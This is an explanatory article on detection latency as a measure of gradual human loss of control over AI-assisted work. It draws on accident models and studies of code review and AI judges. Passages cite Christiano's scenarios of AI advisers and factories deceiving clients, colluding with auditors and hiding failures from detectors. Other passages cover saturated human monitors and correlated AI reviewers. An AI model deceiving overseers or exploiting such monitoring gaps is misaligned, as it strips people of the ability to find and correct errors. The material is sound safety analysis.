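# Lengthening error detection latency as a sign of gradual loss of control

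## What is error detection latency, and what is gradual loss of control?

Error detection latency is the time between an error entering a piece of work and someone responsible recognising it. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers use the term for the delay between a fault and the alarm that reports it, often a fraction of a second. In offices, hospitals and software companies, the delay can run to weeks or years and can grow without anybody deciding that it should. Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in people's ability to notice and correct what their systems do, with no single moment of failure. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use this and similar terms for a future in which people hand more and more work to AI systems and end up unable to steer the result. If errors go undetected for longer as AI does more of the work, and people discover them through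 the damage they cause, human judgment of that work may be failing well before any visible crisis.

### One payroll error, four dates

An invented case shows why the definition matters. A company that runs care homes employs 40 night workers, whose contracts promise a higher rate for hours after midnight. The company uses an AI coding assistant to rewrite the payroll rule for night shifts. The new rule pays those hours at the day rate, an engineer approves it without noticing the error, and it goes live on 1 March. Each night worker loses £60 a month.

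Pay goes out on the 28th. On 28 March the payroll system prints its usual summary, which shows total night pay £2,400 lower than in February, but nobody looks at that line. On 20 June the payroll manager compares a payslip with a contract and sees that the rule is wrong. An engineer installs a corrected rule on 15 July.

| Date | Event | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Onset: the wrong rule goes live | 0 |
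| 28 March | First sign: the summary shows the drop in night pay | 27 |
| 20 June | Recognition: the manager sees that the rule is wrong | 111 |
| 15 July | Correction: an engineer replaces the rule | 136 |

Detection latency here is 111 days, from onset to recognition. For the first 27 days, the company's pay figures showed no trace of the problem, and for the next 84 the evidence sat in a file. Correction took another 25 days after recognition. If the company logs its errors in a ticketing system, it probably tracks only those last 25 days, because a ticket opens when somebody recognises a problem. It could then halve its ticket time without noticing that its detection latency had doubled.

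Latency also doesn't measure total harm. The wrong rule produced four bad pay runs, which cost the workers £9,600. The last went out on 28 June, eight days after the manager had understood the problem.

Even the onset is debatable. The assistant wrote the faulty line some time in February, the engineer approved it later, and no worker lost money until 28 March. A payroll department would sensibly count from the go-live date, while someone studying code review would count from approval, since the review had missed the error from then on. Either way, someone has to work out the date from a change log once the error is known, and an organisation without one may never manage it.

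Latency also depends on whose recognition counts. Suppose that on 4 April, 34 days after onset, a night worker checks her payslip against her contract and writes to the help desk that her pay is wrong. The help desk correctly replies that the figure matches the system and closes the query. On 12 May, day 72, a contractor who maintains the software spots the mismatch, mentions it to a colleague and moves on. The latency is 34 days if the worker's recognition counts, 72 if the contractor's does and 111 if the manager's does. It would be longer still for a regulator who wanted to know when the directors knew. "Someone responsible" is best read as a person with both the duty to check the work and the authority to have it corrected, which in this company means the manager. If the worker's recognition counted, a company could have a short latency even though its help desk dismissed correct reports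 of errors.

The 111-day latency does not show why the manager looked. If she found the error in her quarterly sample of payslips, which her job requires, that is internal discovery, meaning that the people or systems responsible for checking the work found it. If she looked because a lawyer wrote on behalf of a worker who had missed her rent, that is discovery through harm, meaning that the error came to light by damaging someone downstream. The latency is the same in both cases, but in the first the company has a check that works slowly, and in the second it has no evidence that its checks would ever have found the error. Mixed cases are common, and the practical test is what set off the search. If a complaint prompts an audit and the audit finds the rule, that counts as discovery through harm. Discovery through harm can also be faster. If the help desk had taken the April complaint seriously,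 the company would have recognised the error within about five weeks, but still only because a worker had lost money.

### Evaluation as the steering step

Evaluation is the human ability to tell whether work, including work done by AI, is good. It lets people steer because it connects seeing a result to correcting it. The management scholars Anthony and Govindarajan divide a control system into a detector, which measures what is happening; an assessor, which compares the measurement with a standard; an effector, which changes behaviour if the comparison shows a need for it; and a network that carries information among them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) build on this scheme and on older work in cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it requires,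 among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

In the payroll case, the detector worked on 28 March and the effector worked in July. In between, the company had the number but lacked an assessor, since nobody checked the number against a contract. Chin and colleagues come closest to the idea of detection latency when they list lagging indicators among the ways sensing can fail. The payroll error shows that a long delay can also occur when sensing works properly.

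They also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates. The manager could recognise the error because she knew the terms of night workers' contracts. If the people who once did payroll by hand had retired, and nobody had learned what they knew, a reader of the same payslip could not have recognised the error. Software could check payslips, but somebody would then have to judge whether it was checking them against the right standard.

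This can happen without any part of the system breaking. The payroll software followed its rule exactly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that safety-critical industries use to understand accidents. Under this method, a system is safe while its controllers keep it within set limits, and it can drift outside them even when every component behaves as intended.

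Control also comes in levels, and Chin and colleagues stress that one party can lose it while another keeps it. The night workers, for example, lost control of part of their wages in March, while the company still ran its care homes. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption is enough.

### Gradual loss of control

The best-known definitions of loss of control describe extreme outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words and adds that this can happen because people passively cede control or because AI systems actively undermine it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for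 Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control by name, as an accumulation of lesser disruptions that weakens society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. The broader idea of gradual loss of control requires no such event and comes mainly from two earlier works.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), set out the first of them in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of the essay is about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. If someone wants Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nothing gives a quick score, so the helper has to understand why the help is good. Christiano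 also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well. Machine learning improves a system by trying enormous numbers of variations against a score, which makes the pursuit of anything with a score far more powerful while human reasoning about everything else stays roughly the same.

Christiano expects people to cope for a while. They notice that a score no longer tracks the goal behind it, choose a better score and forbid the worst abuses. Then the systems grow too complex for that, and the repairs are also made by trial and error against some other score. In one of his examples, law enforcement reduces complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. Optimising for fewer complaints therefore also removes signs that would have revealed the problem. Many people still have a vague sense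 that something has gone wrong and push for reform, mostly in the wrong direction, while well-informed people disagree in good faith because living standards really are rising. There may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

Human approval is an easily measured goal, and developers use it to train AI systems. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the AI system until its answers score well on that model's predictions. The system therefore learns from what raters approve of when they compare the answers, and training doesn't penalize an error that no rater notices.

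Christiano took the theme further in a short story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Factories, investment and defence run on AI systems that people can no longer follow, so people judge them by results. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which the client discovers on trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. People respond to such failures with more audits, cameras and penalties, which work until the systems for detecting problems fail in a way that no report reveals. Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast, and wrote that it made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, each by a fair margin. The story illustrates how people could go from discovering fraud through their losses to never discovering failures.

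Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms need workers, whose wages then pay for what firms sell. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up around 70%. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern state or economy without it. If AI systems come to do the work, states and economies will no longer depend on people, and any firm or country that holds back from using AI will lose out to competitors. People might stay rich but lose their influence or, in a worse case, struggle to afford food and land. Either could happen even if each AI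 system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice gradual loss of control and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "Not necessarily". Nearly all the reasons they give there are about coordination, since companies that profit from replacing people will use the profits to influence the state and the public opinion that might have restrained them. Their case that people might not notice is thinner and scattered through the paper. They say that growth and apparent prosperity can mask a shift in economic power, that the harms may be hard to recognise in advance, and that government decisions may become too complex for human reviewers, who may then depend on yet more AI. That last possibility bears most directly on detection latency, because reviewers would be relying on AI to assess AI. The measurements they propose, such as AI's share of GDP or the fraction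 of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, track who makes decisions and would not show how long mistakes last.

In the standard story of a sudden takeover, an AI system with its own aims turns on people on a particular day, perhaps after a period of deceit. Human judgment might be excellent until then but come too late. Neither the first part of Christiano's essay nor *Gradual Disempowerment* needs a plot or a date, though the second part of the essay does end in an abrupt breakdown, brought on by AI systems that seek influence. In the first part of Christiano's essay, people lose the ability to tell what is going wrong, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account they might be able to tell perfectly well but be unable to change it. A measure of how quickly people recognise errors would therefore be much better at detecting the first kind of decline than the second.

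Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies, Jedlička argues, reflect on what is happening to them, organise and fight. The objection is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues spend far more pages on pressure than on resistance. It has less force against Christiano, who expects populist movements to form and even some states to slow down, but thinks the movements will choose the wrong targets and the states will fall behind. Jedlička also stresses that people respond to their interpretation of a situation more than to the situation itself, as when a false rumour of insolvency brings down a sound bank. This point also seems to weaken the objection, because a society that misreads its own condition may resist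 fiercely and still resist the wrong thing, and the ability to read that condition correctly is in doubt.

Delegation alone is not loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that permanent disempowerment could happen without an initial disaster, but they point out that people who hand over authority may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts disempowerment has to explain how people would lose those too. The care-home company gives up nothing important by letting software calculate its wages, as long as someone there can still read a contract, spot a wrong payslip and get the rule changed.

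## Why would slower discovery of errors mean that control is slipping?

One slow discovery proves little, because any company can be unlucky with a payroll rule. The argument is about a trend, in which average detection latency rises over months or years and more and more errors come to light through the damage they do. It rests on four premises:

- People control a piece of work only if they recognise its errors in time to correct them.
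- The later people recognise an error, the more other work has come to depend on it.
- Checking is falling behind when latency rises and discovery through harm makes up a growing share of all discoveries.
- Checking can fall behind for a long time while output grows and everyone seems satisfied.

If all four are true, people can be losing control of their work while the figures they usually watch look fine. No published work appears to make the whole argument, though several from 2026 make parts of it, mostly about software and AI companies' own research.

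### Definitions and claims about the world

The premise that control requires timely recognition is a definition that follows from the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that Chin and colleagues describe. No observation could refute it, but someone could prefer a different definition. For example, an owner who cares only about the total bill might call the care-home company well controlled as long as its errors stay cheap. Whether recognition is timely is a factual question, and the answer depends on the error. The company can repay a night worker a year late, but it can't make a stranger forget a resident's medical file. No single number of days therefore marks the loss of control.

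Other work does not always come to depend on undetected errors. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about research done with AI, argues that delay alone does no damage. A speculative idea can go unchecked for months as long as everybody can see that it is speculative. Problems start when someone designs an experiment around it or uses it as a premise for another claim. Latency is therefore most dangerous where people or machines reuse work quickly. AI agents do this constantly as they carry out long chains of steps with little supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the problem of an agent keeping and reusing a faulty result separately from that of one error influencing several later events.

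*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at Lovable, a service whose AI agent builds apps. The agent wrote a login check with reversed logic, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the mistake, more than 170 apps were released with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The paper classes 152 of 695 incidents from two public databases as failures that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people. The databases contain only reported incidents, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are.

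So far, the evidence that things can look good while errors go undiscovered is mostly argument. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an economy in which "measured activity rises, but hidden debt accumulates" because people can't afford to verify what AI agents produce. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes a similar case about firms that replace staff with AI: they may keep up their output while losing the ability to recover from trouble, and learn this only when something breaks. There is at least one relevant experiment, reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Its 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to expose them.

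The remaining premise, that rising latency and a rising harm share show checking falling behind, is partly arithmetic.

### A model with two rates

Suppose an error has just entered the work. It is discovered when checkers find it or when it does damage, whichever happens first. The review rate, $r$, is the chance per month of the former, and the harm rate, $s$, is the chance per month of the latter. Both rates apply continuously, so a review rate of 0.9 a month amounts to about a 3% chance each day.

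If both rates stay constant, the share of errors still undetected after $t$ months is $e^{-(r+s)t}$. The mean latency is $1/(r+s)$, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Each route accounts for a share of discoveries proportional to its rate, so people discover a share $s/(r+s)$ of errors through harm.

Now hold the harm rate at 0.1 a month and let the review rate fall.

| Review rate $r$ | Harm rate $s$ | Mean latency | Share discovered through harm | Share still undetected after a year |
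|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 month | 10% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 months | 50% | 9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 months | 100% | 30% |

In the last row nobody checks for errors, but people still discover each one when it eventually harms somebody. The harm rate therefore sets a ceiling on latency, which here is ten months.

The early part of the decline is hard to see. If the review rate halves, from 0.9 to 0.45, latency rises from 1 month to 1.8 and the harm share from 10% to 18%. A busy company could put that down to chance, even though its checkers have become half as effective. Both measures change most when little checking is left, which is a weakness in an early warning sign.

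The latency and the harm share determine the review rate, which is the share of errors that checkers found divided by the mean latency. In the middle row, that is 0.5 divided by 5, or 0.1. In this model, a longer latency together with a larger harm share must therefore mean a lower review rate.

Real checking rarely happens at a constant rate. In software, colleagues usually review a change once, before it goes live, and may never look at it again. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors in that review and the rest go unnoticed until they do damage, at the same harm rate of 0.1. If we count the errors caught in review as found immediately, mean latency is again 1 month and the harm share is again 10%. If reviewers catch half, the figures are 5 months and 50%, and if they catch nothing, 10 months and 100%. As long as the harm rate is constant, the harm share equals the harm rate multiplied by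 the mean latency, however the checking is arranged.

The averages can still mislead when the work is mixed. Suppose staff write half of a company's documents and check them well, at a review rate of 0.9, while AI writes the other half and nobody checks those. Overall latency is 5.5 months and the harm share is 55%, close to what the company would see if it checked everything badly. The two situations need quite different remedies, so the company needs to split the figures by who or what did the work.

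### The stock of undetected errors

Latency also affects how many undetected errors the work contains at any moment. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. If 60 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays ten minutes, the shop has ten customers in it on average. The law applies even when rates vary, provided the long-run averages are stable.

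The stock of undiscovered errors equals the number of new errors per month multiplied by the mean detection latency in months. With 100 new errors a month, the stock is 100 at a latency of 1 month, 500 at 5 months and 1,000 at 10 months. If a tenth of the stock surfaces through harm each month, the number of errors found this way rises from 10 to 50 to 100, even though people are making no more mistakes than before.

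The stock of undetected errors takes time to build up, and in the meantime the records look better. Suppose the review rate drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The company had been finding 100 errors a month, 90 of them by checking. In the first month after the drop it finds about 28, 14 through checking and 14 through harm. A manager who tracks the number of errors found would see an apparent improvement of almost three quarters. After a year the number found has climbed back to about 93 a month, but the stock has risen from 100 to roughly 460. This is the most concrete reason to believe that checking can fall behind while the records look good, because fewer checks produce fewer reported errors, and most organisations count reported errors.

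### Two cases that the figures can misread

Suppose that the inflow of errors doubles to 200 a month while the review rate stays at 0.9. Latency is still 1 month and the harm share is still 10%, but the stock of undiscovered errors has doubled to 200, and 20 errors a month now hurt somebody, up from 10. Whether control has slipped depends on why the inflow doubled. If the company is doing twice as much work of the same quality, its checkers have kept pace. If it is making twice as many mistakes in the same amount of work, something is wrong that latency can't reveal. Latency only measures what happens to errors after they are made, so anyone who relies on it also needs an estimate of the inflow.

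The other awkward case is a falling harm rate. In the middle row of the table, both rates are 0.1. If the harm rate drops to 0.02, latency rises from 5 months to 8.3, while the harm share falls from 50% to 17%. Someone who looked only at the harm share would conclude that checking had improved, although it had not changed.

The problem gets worse if both rates fall together. With a review rate of 0.1 and a harm rate of 0.01, latency is about 9 months and the harm share is 9%. That is almost the same share as in the healthy company at the top of the table, even though that company's checkers were nine times as effective. Dividing the checkers' share by the latency still gives the correct review rate of 0.1, so the argument needs both the share and the latency.

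Neither figure shows why the harm rate fell. The errors may have become trivial, in which case a longer latency hardly matters and the company would be right to spend its time on something else. Or the damage may have become harder to see, because it fell on people who don't complain or was spread thinly over thousands of accounts. The figures would be the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires sampling old work, looking for errors in it and estimating the harm they caused.

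### Reviewers who can't keep up

The usual explanation for a falling review rate in 2026 is that AI systems produce far more work than people did, while the number of people checking it has barely changed. If output and errors both double and reviewers give each item half as much attention, the review rate might fall from 0.9 to 0.45 while the inflow of errors rises from 100 to 200 a month. The error stock would grow from 100 to about 364, and harm would reveal about 36 errors a month instead of 10.

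*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) describes experiments that assume a reviewer who never misjudges a claim but can check only a limited number, chosen at random. They show that this kind of checking works least well when a large document contains only a few errors. For example, if a report has 100 claims, two of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 50, the chance of missing both errors is about 25%. If the report grows to 1,000 claims, still with two errors, and the reviewer still checks only 50, the chance is about 90%. AI output that is mostly correct fits this pattern well, so better AI systems don't necessarily make checking easier.

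*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change among 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set out to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before accepting, or merging, it. The firm reached that goal in April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer also roughly doubled, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

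However, developers reversed changes no more often than before, and the rate of fixes after merging stayed flat. These two standard measures of bad code are the study's best evidence against the argument, and the simplest explanation is that the automated reviewers worked. But the figures could also have stayed flat while errors piled up undetected. The study ended in the month when the firm hit its target, so mistakes from the busiest period had the least time to surface. The data can't settle which explanation is right.

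Developers report that code review is under strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there in the summer of 2026. Interviewees linked AI-assisted work to larger and more numerous pull requests, tired reviewers, and shallow or skipped reviews. Of those surveyed, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some of that shift is welcome, because AI tools now catch many of the small faults. But people who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation between self-reports, and overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI.

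The evidence for thinner review is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents attracted more comments on average than human ones, and interprets this as more active engagement by reviewers. However, comments are a doubtful guide to human review, because *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in popular code repositories. About 61% of those pull requests had no recorded review, although the paper warns that maintainers may have looked at them without leaving a trace.

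A review rate measures discoveries, and counting reviews is a poor substitute. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep a human reviewer but where pressure turns the review into confirmation. More hours might not fix this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reading finished outputs and have to supervise the work as it happens.

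The closest published argument to the latency argument is in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. It describes how AI companies are handing their research to AI agents, including the reviewing of other agents. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues propose that governments track "time-to-review-and-patch", the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, then to human review, and then to a fix. They argue that if a surge of flags lengthens that time, human review is saturated and governments may need to step in. At 50 flags a week, an incident that produced 5,000 would take 100 weeks to clear, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency.

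This is the same basic idea, but narrower. Time-to-review-and-patch includes the repair, which detection latency leaves out, and it averages only over issues that a monitor has flagged. For errors that no monitor notices, Pistillo and colleagues suggest a separate test, in which a company plants flaws in agents' work and measures how many get past both the monitors and the staff. They don't use the discovery of errors through harm as a signal.

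Two other works describe how oversight can weaken gradually. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, calls the problem "oversight saturation". Reviewers trust the machine too much, tire of approving things and stop paying attention, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. The report warns that this can happen long before any particular failure gets through. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts, adds that operators review less critically as agents prove useful, which could happen even without a flood of output. It recommends monitoring how people respond to AI agents as well as what the agents do. Neither work treats latency as the measure that connects these changes.

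A falling review rate shows that checkers are finding fewer of the errors present, but it doesn't by itself show that control is slipping, because a company might have chosen it. The company could decide that AI-written meeting notes aren't worth checking, and keep staff who could check them if it changed its mind. Control slips only if the company could not raise the review rate again when it needed to. Reid and colleagues describe a test that would help here, though they propose it for a different purpose. Reviewers examine cases from past work with plenty of time, and the results are compared with what they catch at their normal workload. If they find the errors when they have time, the company is short of reviewing time and can hire or slow down. If they miss the errors even then, the problem is their ability to evaluate the work, and more reviewing time won't bring the latency back down.

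## What do accident models say about errors that lie dormant?

Researchers have studied undetected errors in power stations, aircraft and hospitals for decades, and much of their vocabulary comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how he came to the subject. In the early 1970s, Reason was making tea when his cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. He began collecting everyday slips like this one. Reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and other disasters of the 1980s increasingly blamed organisations as well as the last person to touch the controls, and Reason also became more interested in the role of organisations.

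James Reason distinguished between active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake or a broken rule by someone working directly on the system, such as a pilot or a control-room operator, and its effects usually show quickly. A latent condition is a weakness, such as a poor design or a skipped repair, that lies dormant until other events turn it into an accident. In 1988 Reason compared these weaknesses to pathogens that live in a body without yet making it ill. In his 1990 book *Human Error*, he used the term "latent failures". By 1997 he had switched to "latent conditions" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

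Reason thought that people could find latent conditions before an accident, whereas active errors are hard to predict. If he was right, a long detection latency for a latent condition means that people missed something they could have found. Latent conditions also fit the two-rate model. A dormant weakness does harm only when something else goes wrong, so its harm rate is low. For example, a weakness that matters only in an emergency that happens about once every four years has a harm rate of roughly 0.02 a month. With a review rate of 0.9 a month, people find it in just over a month on average. If checking stops, it lasts about 50 months on average.

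### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They had been feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Three emergency pumps started automatically, and fourteen seconds into the accident an operator saw that they were running. But a closed valve on each of the two emergency water lines blocked the water. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in about two minutes. Eight minutes in, someone realised that no water was arriving, and an operator, Craig Faust, found the two valves shut and opened them.

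Plant staff had closed the same valves on 26 March for a routine test of the emergency pumps. The official inquiry could not establish whether the error then lay dormant for two days. It gave three likely explanations, which imply very different latencies.

| Explanation | Onset | Detection latency |
|---|---|---|
| Staff never reopened the valves after the test | 26 March | About two days |
| Someone closed them by mistake from outside the control room after the test | Unknown, 26–28 March | Anything up to two days |
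| Control-room operators closed them by mistake as the accident began | 28 March | At most eight minutes |

If the first explanation is right, the lights had shown the problem for two days, and the plant had no systematic check of valve positions at shift changes. The error would also have come from a check, since staff had closed the valves to test the pumps. If the third is right, this was an active failure that operators corrected within minutes, and there was no dormant error.

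The inquiry found that the valves, which cut off emergency water for eight minutes, had no significant effect on the outcome apart from adding to the operators' confusion. The serious damage came from a relief valve that opened as designed, then stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A panel light showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

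### Turner's incubation period

The operators had other evidence about the relief valve. Water escaping through it heated a drain pipe, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the relief valve or another one nearby had been leaking slightly, so the operators were used to readings of around 200°F. During the accident the pipe reached 285°F. The shift supervisor, who remembered readings of about 230°F, attributed that heat to the valve's normal opening.

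The sociologist Barry Turner had described this kind of misreading a year earlier in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which he based on inquiries into British accidents and disasters over an 11-year period. The article *Barry Turner* lists the stages of his theory. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then build up unnoticed during an incubation period, until a precipitating event reveals them. People may see warning signs during the incubation period, but they misunderstand them or come to regard them as normal. The latter is related to what sociologists call normalization of deviance, in which a group accepts departures from its own standard because nothing bad has happened yet.

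Turner's account of incubation adds people's beliefs to the latent conditions in the plant that Reason describes. The operators could see the pipe's temperature, but the leak had led them to believe that a high reading meant nothing, so better instruments would not have helped much.

### The arithmetic of layers

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model began in 1987, when Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason put holes in them. The planes stood for defence in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of placing several barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Reason redrew the picture several times, including in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organisational Accidents*. In 2000, he simplified it for a medical audience into slices of Swiss cheese, an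 image suggested by the air-safety investigator Rob Lee.

Layers are attractive because their miss rates multiply if they fail independently. If three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, get past all three. If all three miss the same errors, 1 in 10 gets through, the same as with one check.

Most real checks fall somewhere in between, and even a small overlap in what they miss lets many more errors through. Suppose that each of three checks misses 10% of errors, that 1% of errors are invisible to all three, and that their other misses are independent. About 1.07% of errors then get through, or 1 in 93, which is more than ten times as many as with fully independent checks. A fourth check of the same kind would barely help, since it would miss the same 1%. Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still catch 90%.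 The review rate for errors in the shared blind spot is zero however many of these checks there are, so people discover them only through harm.

*Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* (Howd, 2018) quotes a similar warning from Turner, that an organisation is "building-in catastrophic potential" if it coordinates its decision-makers by having them all neglect the same kind of consideration. If the care-home company had asked three reviewers to compare its new payroll rule with the old code, and none of them had opened a night worker's contract, all three could have approved the rule, even if they had nothing else in common.

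### AI that checks AI

At the firm that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers came to review more code changes than people did. Such reviewers add less protection if they make the same mistakes as each other or as the AI that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that reviewers from the same model family as that AI will repeat its errors, but notes that none of the papers it cites had tested that arrangement directly.

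Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, came closer to testing it, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the work together found 64 of the errors (43%). One review by that model and one by a model from another developer together found 85 (57%). The two reviews in this mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors separately, with 35 in common, compared with about 24 expected if the reviews had been independent.

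Song's result is only suggestive. Two reviews by the other model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song is the preprint's sole author, used an automated matcher to decide which errors counted as found, and could not check the same-model records against raw output.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers and counted an error whenever a judge disagreed with a trusted label. Three leading models from different developers were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If two judges each err 8% of the time, a correlation that high implies that the second is right on only about 40% of the cases that the first gets wrong. An independent judge would be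 right on 92% of them. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation of their errors. By this formula, the three judges provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4.

In some of those shared errors, the judges may have been right and the label wrong. Judges this accurate make so few errors that even a few bad labels could account for much of the correlation. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors, even between language models and a different type of AI judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions. Those correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event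 makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Buying a second model from another company may not solve the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as models from the same developer. Weaker, openly available models made quite different errors from the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07) but were much less accurate. A vote among all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among the three leading models.

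The best evidence on the other side is in *Broken by Default* (2026), which gave models 89 pieces of their own code, each with a security flaw that an automated prover had confirmed. When asked to look for vulnerabilities, the models recognised 70 of them (79%). So a model can catch many of its own errors if someone tells it what kind to look for. But because all 89 pieces were flawed, the result doesn't show how often the models would have wrongly flagged sound code, and people soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

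### Critics of the Swiss cheese model

Some critics say the Swiss cheese model is vague because it doesn't specify what counts as a slice or a hole in a real organisation. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, showed the unlabelled diagram to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. Most understood that a slice was a barrier, but few realised that a hole could stand for a latent condition as well as an unsafe act, and only about half read the arrow as a path towards an accident.

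Others object that the Swiss cheese model is linear. Nancy Leveson, who developed the accident method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, called the model a version of a 1930s model of falling dominoes, with slices in place of dominoes. She also objected that it assumes independent barriers, an assumption that fails when the checks share blind spots.

The most serious criticism is that the model can be made to fit any accident after it has happened. Reason himself expected investigators to find latent conditions in every investigation, and to find more the deeper they looked. He accepted that no experiment could refute the model, but replied that he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. Two safety researchers on the podcast The Safety of Work called this defence "the worst excuse possible" for an academic.

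Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason, arguing that his critics attacked the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignored earlier versions, one of which included feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks. They also see the loose picture as useful because people with different jobs can share it. They suggest that some critics had reputations to make or rival methods to sell. That may be true, and Reason ran a consultancy himself, but these motives don't affect whether the criticisms are correct.

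A 1993 version of Reason's model partly addresses Leveson's objection about independence. Reason added a path by which managers' decisions weaken the defences directly, so one decision to cut maintenance could open holes in several layers at once. But neither this version nor the argument that the picture is useful as a shared language resolves the complaint about hindsight, because a model that fits every accident can't identify which organisations are heading for one.

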